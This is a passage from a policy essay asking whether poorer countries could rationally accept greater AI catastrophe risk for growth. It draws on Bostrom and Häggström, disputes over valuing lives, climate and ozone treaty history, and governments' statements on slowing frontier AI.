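The argument depends on people's actual preferences, though, and a limit calculated from a utility function does not establish what those are. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper on these grounds. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a 1,000-year life. Telling such people that the gamble is in their true interests would also be paternalistic. Neither Häggström nor Bostrom surveyed anyone, and Bostrom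 accepts that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests.

### Priority to the worst off

Bostrom also argues for speed on the moral ground that policy should give priority to people who are badly off. A poor person would usually benefit more from $100 than a rich person would. On this view, the poor person would have a stronger claim to the money even if both benefited equally, for example because the rich person had run out of cash and needed a taxi home.

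In the two-country example with logarithmic utility, the limits were 36 per cent in the rich country and 50 per cent in the poor one. If the countries have equal populations, a planner who simply adds up everyone's well-being should accept a risk of up to 42 per cent. Counting well-being in the poor country ten times as heavily raises this to 48 per cent. Giving the poor country even more weight cannot raise it above 50 per cent, the poor country's own limit.

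The result also depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer is no great advantage. That view would favour a later launch because it gives priority to the young, who could lose most of a normal life in a catastrophe. He rejects the view because AI might restore old people to full health, which would make their extra years as valuable as anyone's.

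Concern for the worst off can support either speed or caution. Bostrom gives priority to people who would be badly off without AI, which favours speed. A planner could instead give priority to whoever ends up worst off, including everyone who died in a catastrophe, which favours caution. For example, if the planner adds up the square roots of people's lifetime utilities, so that a gain counts for more in a life that goes badly, the limit on acceptable risk for the two countries together falls from 42 to 24 per cent.

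### Pricing lives in poor countries

Critics often object that a low VSL treats poor people's lives as less important. The best-known example is *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991), a World Bank memo signed by the Bank's chief economist. It suggested encouraging polluting industries to move to poorer countries. The memo measured the cost of illness and death by lost earnings, which are lowest where wages are lowest, and called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in such places "impeccable".

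According to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), Lant Pritchett, a younger economist, wrote the passage as an ironic aside in a seven-page critique of a World Bank report, and Lawrence Summers signed the memo after a quick look. Pritchett says that someone later cut the memo to one page, without the context, before it reached the press. Summers has since called its basic sentiment "obviously all wrong". According to Grist's *logical but totally insane*, Brazil's environment secretary told Summers that the reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane", and lost his job soon afterwards.

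A similar dispute broke out in 1995 at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. David Pearce of University College London and his colleagues had estimated the damage from global warming, including deaths. Their VSL ranged from $1.5 million in the richest countries down to $100,000 in poorer ones, according to New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995).

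These values could have affected policy. The Independent reported that the economists put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at only 1.5 to 2 per cent of the world economy, although most of the deaths would be in developing countries. Some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were higher than this, which governments could have used to justify doing nothing.

India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the procedures "absurd and discriminatory" in a letter that the Global Commons Institute (GCI), a campaign group, included in a submission. At a meeting in Geneva in July, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru complained of errors, according to Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet*. The economists included R. K. Pachauri of an Indian research institute, so they were not all from rich countries. Pearce saw the dispute as one between scientific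 and political correctness, and suggested that the IPCC could leave the chapter out.

The IPCC kept the chapter. In October, governments approved a summary that recorded reservations about the different values placed on lives, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Times Higher Education reported that, according to the summary, the authors would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally.

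The effect of valuing lives equally depends on the value chosen. Suppose warming kills 20 people in rich countries and 80 in poor ones. If each rich-country death is valued at $1.5 million and each poor-country death at $100,000, the total loss is $38 million. Using the average of $380,000 for every death treats everyone the same but leaves the total unchanged. Using the rich-country value for everyone raises it to $150 million. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that the panel had already recommended uniform values.

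Economists can also correct for income with equity weights, which count a poorer country's gains and losses more heavily because a dollar matters more to a poor person. The IPCC describes using average values for everyone as a special case of this approach.

In the two-country example, a year of life is worth six years of consumption in the rich country, or $240,000, and three years in the poor country, or $6,000. With logarithmic utility, a dollar matters 20 times as much in the poor country, so the weighted value of a year of life there is $120,000. Equity weights reduce the difference between the two countries' values from 40-fold to twofold. The remaining difference comes from the model's assumption that life on a low income contains less well-being. If v were 6 in both countries, the weighted values would be equal.

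Equity weights change the joint risk limit for the two countries but not either country's own limit, since within each country the same weight applies to everything people could gain or lose. If a planner adds up gains and losses in dollars, the joint limit is 37 per cent, close to the rich country's own. With equity weights it rises to 42 per cent, because the poor country has the higher limit and its gains and losses now count for more. If AI brought the poor country no extra growth, equity weights would instead lower the joint limit from 36 to 27 per cent.

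The objection about unequal values does not refute the claim that a poor country could rationally accept more risk, because that claim compares two futures for the same people, not their lives with other people's. It does refute any argument that a disaster would be less serious because it mainly killed poor people. An unweighted sum in dollars would count each death in the poor country as one-fortieth as bad as a death in the rich one.

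### Gambling under unfair conditions

Rich countries could also make poor people richer by giving them money, without any gamble. If the rich country in the example gave 5 per cent of its consumption to a poor country with the same population, consumption in the poor country would double to $4,000 a head. If people accept a risk of death because nobody has offered them a safer way out of poverty, the conditions under which they are choosing may be unjust.

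The curvature of utility, γ, determines how much of their willingness such a transfer would remove. With γ = 1, the poor country's limit would fall only from 50 to 46 per cent, and even if the two countries shared their consumption equally, each would have a limit of about 39 per cent. With γ = 2, and v = 3 in the poor country before the transfer, its limit would fall from 8.7 to 4.3 per cent, slightly below the rich country's.

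The World Bank memo replies to this kind of objection. It lists moral reasons, social concerns and inadequate markets among the arguments against moving pollution to poor countries, and warns that opponents could use the same arguments against every Bank proposal for liberalization. Someone who takes a dangerous job because they are poor may also be choosing under unfair conditions, but banning the job without offering an alternative would leave them worse off.

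This reply works for the person who needs the job, but not for an employer who could easily make the work safer. Similarly, a poor country's government has to choose among the options it has, and gambling may be rational if transfers are not among them. But if a rich country could afford those transfers, the injustice of withholding them weakens its case for using the poor country's willingness to gamble to justify building dangerous AI.

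### Danger and delay without consent

A country that helps AI development go ahead also endangers people in other countries. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump the gap in an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas AI companies have not asked the world's population.

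In medicine, each patient can refuse a treatment. Häggström accepts that giving everyone on Earth a similar right to refuse projects that affect many people would amount to banning those projects. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his criticism of Bostrom, he suggests that developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's people before they build superintelligence.

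A global majority might not be cautious. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have about half of the world's population, so if people there were willing to accept more risk, their votes could help approve a gamble that most people in rich countries opposed, and everyone who voted against it would still face the danger.

Voters would also need to know how many gambles they were approving. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development. If developers instead took a 2 per cent risk with each new model, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 models. A country's risk limit likewise applies to all releases combined, not to each one separately.

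Delay affects people without their consent too. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could save some of them, rich countries that insisted on a slowdown would be deciding for people who might prefer to take the risk. Giving every country a veto would let the most cautious one decide for the world if the veto applied to the danger, or the least cautious one if it applied to delay.

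In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader replied that delaying medical progress is a "forgone benefit" rather than a "grave harm". Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, so putting others in danger may need a stronger justification than making them wait for better medicine. The distinction is less clear if a rich country prevents other countries from developing or buying a technology that could save their citizens.

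Häggström considers it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Another critic, Jan Kulveit, complained that Bostrom's comparison of AI to risky surgery left out the patient's right to choose. Bostrom answered that patients normally make the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can help them do so. He also expects the decision about AI to come from processes that are not fully legitimate, and thinks people can still ask how to influence them. But unlike a patient who agrees to surgery, people who accept the risk from AI also impose it on others.

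A government that cares only about its own citizens could ignore all of these objections and still act rationally. The lack of consent counts against its right to impose the gamble on others and, perhaps less strongly, against a rich country's right to impose a long delay.

### Who speaks for a poor country?

Ministers, diplomats and business owners are usually much richer than the people they represent. If income were the only difference, this would make them too cautious. In the example's poor country, a member of the elite who consumed $40,000 a year would have a limit of 36 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the average citizen.

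But the elite may also expect a larger share of the gains. If AI gave them growth of 10 per cent a year while everyone else got 4 per cent, the elite's limit would still be 36 per cent, but the average citizen's would fall to 20 per cent. A government that followed the elite's interests could then support a gamble that most of its citizens should reject. Bostrom notes that some of the people involved in a launch might want AI sooner because success could bring them unusual profits and glory.

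Decision-makers could also be too slow. Bostrom warns that if the people with influence over AI are always healthy and not very old, they may keep preferring to wait while older and sicker people die. Poor people could face the same problem if people who were already comfortable made the decision.

It may still be rational for poor citizens to gamble despite these conflicts. But the thesis about countries depends on governments supporting what their citizens would choose, and the conflicts mean we can't assume they do. A foreign minister's speech is therefore weak evidence of how much risk the country's poorest people would accept. Elections would help only if parties took different positions on AI and voters knew about them.

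### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and Bostrom deliberately leaves their interests out of his paper. Häggström calls this surprising, since Bostrom's earlier work did much to make the case for counting them. He suspects that readers will treat the paper as advice to hurry, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one ethical view.

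Another critic, Oliver Habryka, argued in the online discussion that people living today care about the future of humanity. He suggested that most politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people still had happy lives. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the narrower view as a complete guide to what to do, but that it could be one of several ethical theories that influence the decision in a "moral parliament". He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

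Giving future people more weight changes the results of the two-country example. The combined rate for mortality and discounting was 2 per cent a year. If births replace deaths and each generation counts equally, the planner no longer discounts the future for mortality. The table shows the results with a combined rate of 0.2 per cent, which allows for the chance that something other than AI ends humanity. As before, v is 6 in the rich country and 3 in the poor one.

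| Assumptions | Rich, 2% rate | Poor, 2% rate | Rich, 0.2% rate | Poor, 0.2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, 10% growth forever | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| γ = 1, 10% growth for 40 years | 24% | 35% | 16% | 19% |
| γ = 1, 10% growth forever | 36% | 50% | 71% | 75% |

The gap between the countries narrows in every case, because today's income matters less when most of the people counted have not been born yet. Even without AI, people in the poor country would consume about seven times as much after a century of 2 per cent annual growth.

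With γ = 2, both limits also fall towards zero as the rate does. Future generations would be rich anyway, so AI could add little to their well-being, but extinction would take all of it away. The same eventually happens with γ = 1 if fast growth is temporary. At a rate of 0.02 per cent, both limits are about 3 per cent. They rise only in the unrealistic case where utility is logarithmic and AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year forever, because the gain then grows without bound from one generation to the next.

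Concern for future people can also be a reason to wait. One reader reran Bostrom's timing model, assuming people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. People alive now could still expect to live about 1,000 years, because AI greatly extends lives in the model. If they would give up half of their life expectancy, the best delay would be at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considered.

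Of all these objections, concern for future generations most directly threatens the claim that poorer countries may rationally accept more risk. A government that values its citizens' descendants could be irrational to accept a risk that would be worth taking for living citizens alone. Whether it should value them is a moral question that can't be answered by defining rationality. Häggström himself now considers arguments about the distant future an impractical detour, because AI might kill everyone alive today within a few years.

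Longer lives can raise the limits again, as Jones showed. In the example where AI triples life expectancy in the poor country and doubles it in the rich one, the same reasoning gives limits of 67 per cent for the poor country and 50 per cent for the rich one, even with no gain in consumption. The poor country would then accept more risk because its people die younger, and the difference in consumption would matter little.

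## What do climate and ozone negotiations show about poorer countries and shared risks?

For about forty years, governments have negotiated over two other dangers that no country can escape alone: climate change and the thinning of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. If people on low incomes are more willing to accept a shared danger in return for growth, we would expect poorer countries to have asked for weaker limits in both negotiations.

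However, a government's position depends on how badly the country would suffer, what it would cost to help, and who the government thinks should pay, as well as on its tolerance of danger. A poor country might fear climate change more than a rich one does and still refuse to close a coal plant.

### Growth before emissions cuts

The 1992 UN climate convention gave poorer countries lighter duties. Under its principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", every country has to act, but developed countries have to lead because they have emitted more and can afford more. The convention also makes action by developing countries depend on money and technology from developed ones. It calls development and the eradication of poverty the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries, which is close to what the theory predicts.

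The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle by requiring 37 industrialised countries and the European Community to cut their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It set no targets for developing countries. A few months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95–0 to oppose any agreement that bound the United States unless it also set commitments for developing countries over the same period. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, partly because it exempted China and India. About five years later, China became the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide.

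The list of countries with lighter duties hardly changed as incomes rose. Singapore, South Korea and Qatar were still classed as developing countries, so lighter duties that governments had justified by poverty came to apply to some of the richest people in the world.

India defended the same priorities at the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow. The draft agreement called on countries to "phase out" coal power from plants that do not capture their emissions. In the last hours, India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, proposed "phase down" instead, and the other governments reluctantly accepted. Yadav asked how developing countries could promise to give up coal while they still had to deal with poverty.

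India's stance fits the idea that poorer countries accept more danger for growth, but it could also reflect a concern for fairness. Indians emitted about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide each in 2021, while Americans emitted about 15. A government could believe warming was extremely dangerous and still think the people who had emitted most should stop first.

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave a more direct reason for poorer countries to put growth first. In *Some Economics of Global Warming* (1992), he argued that their best defence against climate change might be their own development. Farming was a tiny part of the American economy but supported around half the population in many poorer countries. As those countries grew richer, fewer of their people would depend on the weather for a living, and the countries could better afford sea walls, air conditioning and doctors.

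Suppose strict limits on emissions would hold poorer countries to 3 per cent growth a year for 40 years. Without limits they would grow by 4 per cent a year, but warming would then take away a fifth of their income. Their final income would be 3.3 times its starting level with the limits and 3.8 times without them. Warming would have to take away more than about a third of their income before the limits left them richer.

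Schelling's argument works because growth makes people less vulnerable to bad weather. Growth would not protect them from extinction, so even if poorer countries were right to put growth first in climate talks, it doesn't follow that they should do the same for AI.

### Exposure and fossil fuels

Some of the strongest demands for action have come from poorer countries. The Alliance of Small Island States, a group of about 40 island and low-lying coastal countries, campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C because rising seas could make some of its members uninhabitable. The least developed countries, a UN category that covers most of the world's poorest states, also supported the lower limit. At the 2009 conference in Copenhagen, the Pacific island state of Tuvalu asked for talks on a new binding agreement, but China and India were among the countries that opposed the request. The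 Paris Agreement of 2015 committed governments to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

Income does not explain these alliances. The island group includes rich Singapore and poor Guinea-Bissau, which both have coastlines the sea could flood. China and India were poorer than Singapore but much richer than many of the countries that wanted the stricter limit.

However, a lower limit on warming would have cost many of these countries little. In 1994, the island states proposed that developed countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but proposed no such cuts for themselves. Tuvalu emits almost nothing, so its position is weak evidence of how much growth it would give up to be safe, though it is good evidence that Tuvalu feared rising seas.

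Countries that sell fossil fuels have more to lose, and this also predicts their positions fairly well. At the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, more than 80 developed and developing countries supported a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels. Together they produced only 7 per cent of the world's fossil fuels, according to Health Policy Watch's *COP30 ends with plans to make more plans*. Governments left the roadmap out of the final agreement.

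The same dispute blocked the main agreement at the next conference, COP31, which ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the final draft because it did not mention fossil fuels, according to Gulf News' *COP31 climate talks end without major deal* (2026). Saudi Arabia and Russia, which are not poor countries, had opposed any commitment to phase out fossil fuels.

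The position of most poorer countries is less clear. More than 130 countries wanted to reaffirm an earlier promise to move away from fossil fuels, according to Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, dispute the EU's claim that 130 countries supported the roadmap. They report that the African Group, the Arab Group and some of the least developed and small island states did not. They rely on unnamed delegates and write for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries. Both accounts could be correct, because a government can repeat an old promise while refusing a plan to carry it out.

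In either case, poorer countries did not vote as a bloc. Fiji and Panama sided with the EU in the final negotiations. Some delegates from developing countries told the Turkish hosts they opposed any language that would hurt their economies, and one accused European governments of hypocrisy for buying African gas while calling for an end to fossil fuels.

### What people say they would give up

Surveys avoid some of the problems of inferring a country's preferences from its negotiators. In 2021 and 2022, researchers used the Gallup World Poll to ask nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household's income every month to fight global warming.

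Worldwide, 69 per cent said yes, with an average of 78 per cent in the poorest fifth of countries and 62 per cent in the richest fifth. Willingness was also higher in hotter countries, where warming is likely to do more harm. About 89 per cent of people wanted their government to do more, and that share did not vary significantly with national income.

Asking for a share of income makes the answers easier to compare with v, which is also measured relative to a person's own consumption. By Jones's rule, someone with a v of 6 should give up 1 per cent of consumption to remove a yearly risk of death of 0.17 per cent, while someone with a v of 3 should do so only if the risk is at least 0.33 per cent. If v is lower in poorer countries, people there must expect warming to do them considerably more harm, or have other reasons to contribute.

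The answers may exaggerate people's willingness to pay, since nobody had to. In a separate American sample, people who answered yes did give 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who answered no, but the researchers did not run this check in poorer countries. Interviewers also usually telephoned people in rich countries and visited them in poor ones, and people may find it harder to say no in person.

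The UN Development Programme (UNDP) found a similar pattern when it called randomly chosen mobile phones and surveyed more than 73,000 people in 77 countries, which contain 87 per cent of the world's population. According to UNDP's *80 percent of people globally want stronger climate action by governments* (2024), 66 per cent of people in the United States supported stronger action, compared with 67 per cent in Germany and 77 per cent in India. Poorer countries were not always keener, since Italy had the highest support among the big emitters, at 93 per cent. In the least developed countries, 59 per cent were more worried about climate change than a year earlier, compared with 53 per cent worldwide.

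Even people in oil-exporting countries supported change. In Nigeria, 89 per cent wanted a quick move away from fossil fuels, compared with 54 per cent of Americans. But a transition is easier to support if someone else will pay for it, and UNDP also found that 79 per cent of people worldwide thought rich countries should give poorer ones more help.

These results count against the claim that governments act on their people's preferences about risk. India's government weakened the commitment on coal, yet about three-quarters of Indians in the later survey wanted stronger climate action. Their answers might have been different, though, if the survey had mentioned electricity prices.

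### The ozone bargain

Poorer countries had less to fear from a thinner ozone layer. The damage was worst near the poles and smallest in the tropics, and the main threat to health was skin cancer, which is much more common among people with pale skin. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that protecting the ozone layer would bring the United States benefits worth well over 100 times the cost, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer, so acting was worthwhile for the United States even if poorer countries did nothing.

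But poorer countries could have undone much of the benefit. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that destroy ozone, were cheap and useful in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. China and India used few of them in the 1980s but expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators. Neither signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, when other governments agreed to it in 1987.

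The treaty already allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person to wait ten years longer than rich countries before making each cut. When governments later agreed to end CFC production altogether, rich countries had until 1996 and developing countries until 2010.

A delay was not enough for China and India, which said they should not have to pay to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990, governments meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. If a factory in India had to replace its equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, the fund could cover the extra cost. Rich countries offered $160 million for the first three years, and a further $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

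Developing countries also got a real say in how to spend the money. They hold seven of the 14 seats on the fund's committee, and developed countries hold the other seven. If the committee has to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of all members and a majority of each group. In the 1990 agreement, governments also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on whether they received the money and technology.

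From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries that stayed out, and governments later extended the restrictions to exports and to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers as more countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat was crucial because it removed the advantage of letting others protect the ozone layer while continuing to sell CFCs.

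It is hard to tell how much each part of the bargain contributed, because governments introduced the parts within a few years of each other while chemical companies were developing substitutes. The timing of China's and India's decisions suggests that the grace period alone would not have been enough. Every country eventually joined, and they have ended about 99 per cent of the production and use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

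In 2016, governments used the same approach for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment sets different timetables for cutting their use:

| Countries | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China and all of Africa | No increase after 2024 | 80% cut by 2045 |
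| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | No increase after 2028 | 85% cut by 2047 |

Malawi has to act before Kuwait, which is far richer but is very hot and depends heavily on air conditioning. The slowest timetable therefore does not go to the poorest countries. Here too, what a country would have to give up explains its position better than its income does.

### Climate finance from Copenhagen to Antalya

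Climate negotiators have also offered money, but on a much larger scale and with less success. At Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. They reached the target two years late, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). The amount has grown since, but little of it goes to the poorest countries:

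| Year | Total | Low-income countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $11.1 billion | 9.6% |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion | $8.4 billion | 6.3% |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion | $9.6 billion | 7.0% |

The 2024 figure comes to less than $20 per person in low-income countries. Lower-middle-income countries received the largest share, 39 per cent, and most of the public money was in loans, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. The total includes $30.5 billion of private investment that public money helped attract. Only a quarter of the total went to adaptation, according to the OECD, although countries with few emissions mostly need money for adaptation.

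In 2024, governments agreed to raise the yearly amount to $300 billion by 2035. They also set a wider goal of $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources, according to Thwaites (2026) in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*. The following year, they called for tripling the money for adaptation.

The public money needed to meet these goals is now much less certain. Gabbatiss (2026) found in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that public pledges for the next few years came to $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion. Most earlier pledges expired in 2025. The United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts, and among the major donors only the United Kingdom has made a new multi-year pledge. Germany, France and Japan may still make one, which would reduce the fall.

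An early draft at COP31 would have raised adaptation funding to at least $120 billion a year by 2035. Inter Press Service reported that negotiators replaced this figure with an ambition to triple funding, without specifying the starting point. That ambition was also lost when the main agreement collapsed. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had warned that tripling funding would meet less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs, according to UN News' *COP31* (2026).

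Governments at the conference still agreed on 36 other items, including an Adaptation Fund board on which developing countries will keep a majority, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Chatterjee and Kung consider the finance agreements weak, but report that many developing countries would have accepted the main agreement anyway. If so, disappointment over money made the talks harder but did not directly cause their collapse.

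The Multilateral Fund had an easier task than climate finance. Rich countries have contributed more than $4 billion to it since 1991, about 3 per cent of what they raised for climate finance in 2024 alone. Its staff can calculate what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, and the job is finished when the factory stops using CFCs. Replacing a country's power stations and protecting its coast costs far more and has no obvious end, so donors and recipients can argue about the cost indefinitely.

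Trade measures have also caused more resentment in climate policy than under the Montreal Protocol. The EU now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, and many developing countries complained about this at COP31. The charge can put much the same pressure on a foreign steelmaker as the protocol put on a refrigerator exporter, but the EU imposed it alone, without a dedicated fund to pay for cleaner factories abroad.

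Letting countries choose their own targets can help bring poorer countries into an agreement, as money and trade can. The Paris Agreement dropped Kyoto's division between countries with targets and countries without them, and let each government set its own. This approach attracts more countries partly because a government can choose an easy target. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted new plans, according to a draft of the failed COP31 agreement, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Expected warming had fallen from more than 4°C before the Paris Agreement to about 2.6°C if countries carried out all their plans.

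### How far does the comparison with AI go?

According to the UNFCCC draft, developed countries' past emissions amount to about four-fifths of all the carbon dioxide the world could ever emit and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming. Poorer countries can therefore argue that rich ones became rich by using up something that belonged to everyone. AI has no comparable stock of past pollution. The United States and China may be creating most of the danger now, but a slowdown at the frontier would stop them from building systems that no country has yet.

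The argument that countries that can afford more should do more also applies to AI. The complaint that rich countries want to close a route to growth after using it themselves applies too, if an agreement restricts the chips or models that poorer countries can buy but lets rich countries keep the ones they have.

Climate change also does its harm more gradually than AI might. Every extra tenth of a degree makes heatwaves and floods worse, so people can see the danger growing, and cutting emissions helps even if the world misses its target. An AI catastrophe could happen suddenly, with little earlier damage to persuade doubters. In that respect AI is the harder problem, because a poor country that waited for evidence before giving up growth might get that evidence too late.

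Climate change threatens Tuvalu much more than Switzerland, which may hide any effect of income on how much danger a country will tolerate. Human extinction caused by AI would kill people in both countries, so exposure would be more equal and income could matter more than it has for climate change. The positions of small island states do not rule this out, but they suggest that a poor country might still be cautious if it expected to suffer unusually badly from a lesser AI disaster, such as an engineered pandemic.

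AI is more like ozone than climate in how few countries' cooperation is essential. About 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Advanced AI also comes from a few companies in a few countries, whereas every country emits greenhouse gases. This makes it easier to start an AI agreement without the whole world, but it weakens the position of countries that cannot build the technology. China and India obtained the Multilateral Fund because they could have built enough CFC factories to cancel out other countries' cuts. Malawi could not have done so, although it also benefited from the fund. Poorer countries would have more bargaining power over AI if dangerous systems became cheap enough for them to build or host.

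Ozone negotiators also had an unusually good way to catch cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen since about 2012. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Training an AI model leaves no similar trace in the atmosphere. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which need a lot of electricity, but someone can copy a finished model onto a disk. Few poorer countries have the experts or equipment to check whether the leading AI powers are keeping their word, so they might also find this harder than those powers would.

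Substitutes probably made the greatest difference in both the ozone and climate cases. A family buying a refrigerator does not care which chemical keeps the food cold. In 1988, once DuPont expected to be able to sell alternatives to CFCs, it announced that it would stop making them. In climate policy, the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 85 per cent between 2010 and 2020, which reduced the conflict between growth and safety. *COP31* (Carbon Brief, 2026) lists among the summit's main outcomes a target that around 80 countries signed outside the failed agreement, to get 35 per cent of the energy they use from electricity by 2035.

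Existing AI could meet many everyday needs, but it could not replace the systems that might bring explosive growth. A substitute for those would have to be equally capable and something people could control, and nobody yet knows how to build one. Poorer countries that agreed to pace AI development would therefore have to accept a delay without knowing when the safer version would arrive.

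## What have poorer countries said about slowing AI?

Most governments of poorer countries have not said whether AI development should slow down. They have talked much more about getting access to the technology and having a say in its rules. Their interest in AI has grown quickly. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But those concerns could be about falling behind, cyberattacks or human extinction, and only some of these are reasons to slow down.

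### Positions at the General Assembly and Security Council

Nigeria came closest to rejecting a slowdown. Vice President Kashim Shettima refused to surrender the country's future "to paranoia", and said that people could use AI both to wage war and to transform health care, education and farming. The word "paranoia" suggests that his government thinks the fears are exaggerated. The theory about income instead describes a government that takes the danger seriously but still thinks the growth is worth the risk.

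Pakistan was more open to slowing AI. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must be able to limit how quickly AI's capabilities grow, according to Geo News. But he warned against "gatekeeping", saying that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace and used restrictions to hold others back. He wanted every country to take part in the decisions, through the UN.

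Jahangir and Hendrix report that India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. He did not say how fast the leading companies should develop AI. India has more reason than most poorer countries to avoid limits on frontier development, because it hopes to build advanced models itself.

Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo also took no position on how fast AI should advance. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who designs AI, who benefits from it and who bears its risks, according to Dunya News. His Congolese counterpart, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be "mere users" of technologies others had designed. Both wanted more influence over AI, which they could use to speed it up or slow it down.

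The table adds five other countries and sorts all ten by the World Bank's July 2025 income classification.

| Country | Income group | What its government said or did | Attitude to slowing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | Low | Asked for a role in setting standards and backed a fund for AI skills and infrastructure | None stated |
| Bangladesh | Lower-middle | Asked for technology transfer and affordable access | None stated |
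| India | Lower-middle | Defended each nation's right to develop its own models | None stated |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | Signed the Finnish–Norwegian call for control of frontier AI | Supports controls |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | Refused to give in to "paranoia" | Sceptical |
| Pakistan | Lower-middle | Took pacing seriously but rejected "gatekeeping" | Open, on conditions |
| Argentina | Upper-middle | Promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively | Opposed |
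| South Africa | Upper-middle | Signed the call and asked for an African role in making rules | Supports controls |
| Türkiye | Upper-middle | Signed the call and proposed a UN convention on AI | Supports controls |
| Barbados | High | Co-hosted a summit on AI safety | Supports controls |

The five lower-middle-income countries in the table include one that supports controls, one that is sceptical and one that would accept pacing on certain conditions. None of the ten governments said that growth was worth risking catastrophe.

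### Who signed the call for control?

Governments' responses to the Finnish–Norwegian appeal are easy to compare because each government either signed it or did not. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 signatories at its launch on 21 September. They were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission.

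Fifteen of the countries were high-income: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Four were upper-middle-income: Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Kenya was the only lower-middle-income country, and no low-income country signed.

About 65 UN members are high-income and about 75 are low-income or lower-middle-income. Nearly a quarter of the rich countries signed at the launch, but only about 1 per cent of the poorer ones did. If the poorer countries had signed at the same rate as the rich ones, about 17 of them would have signed.

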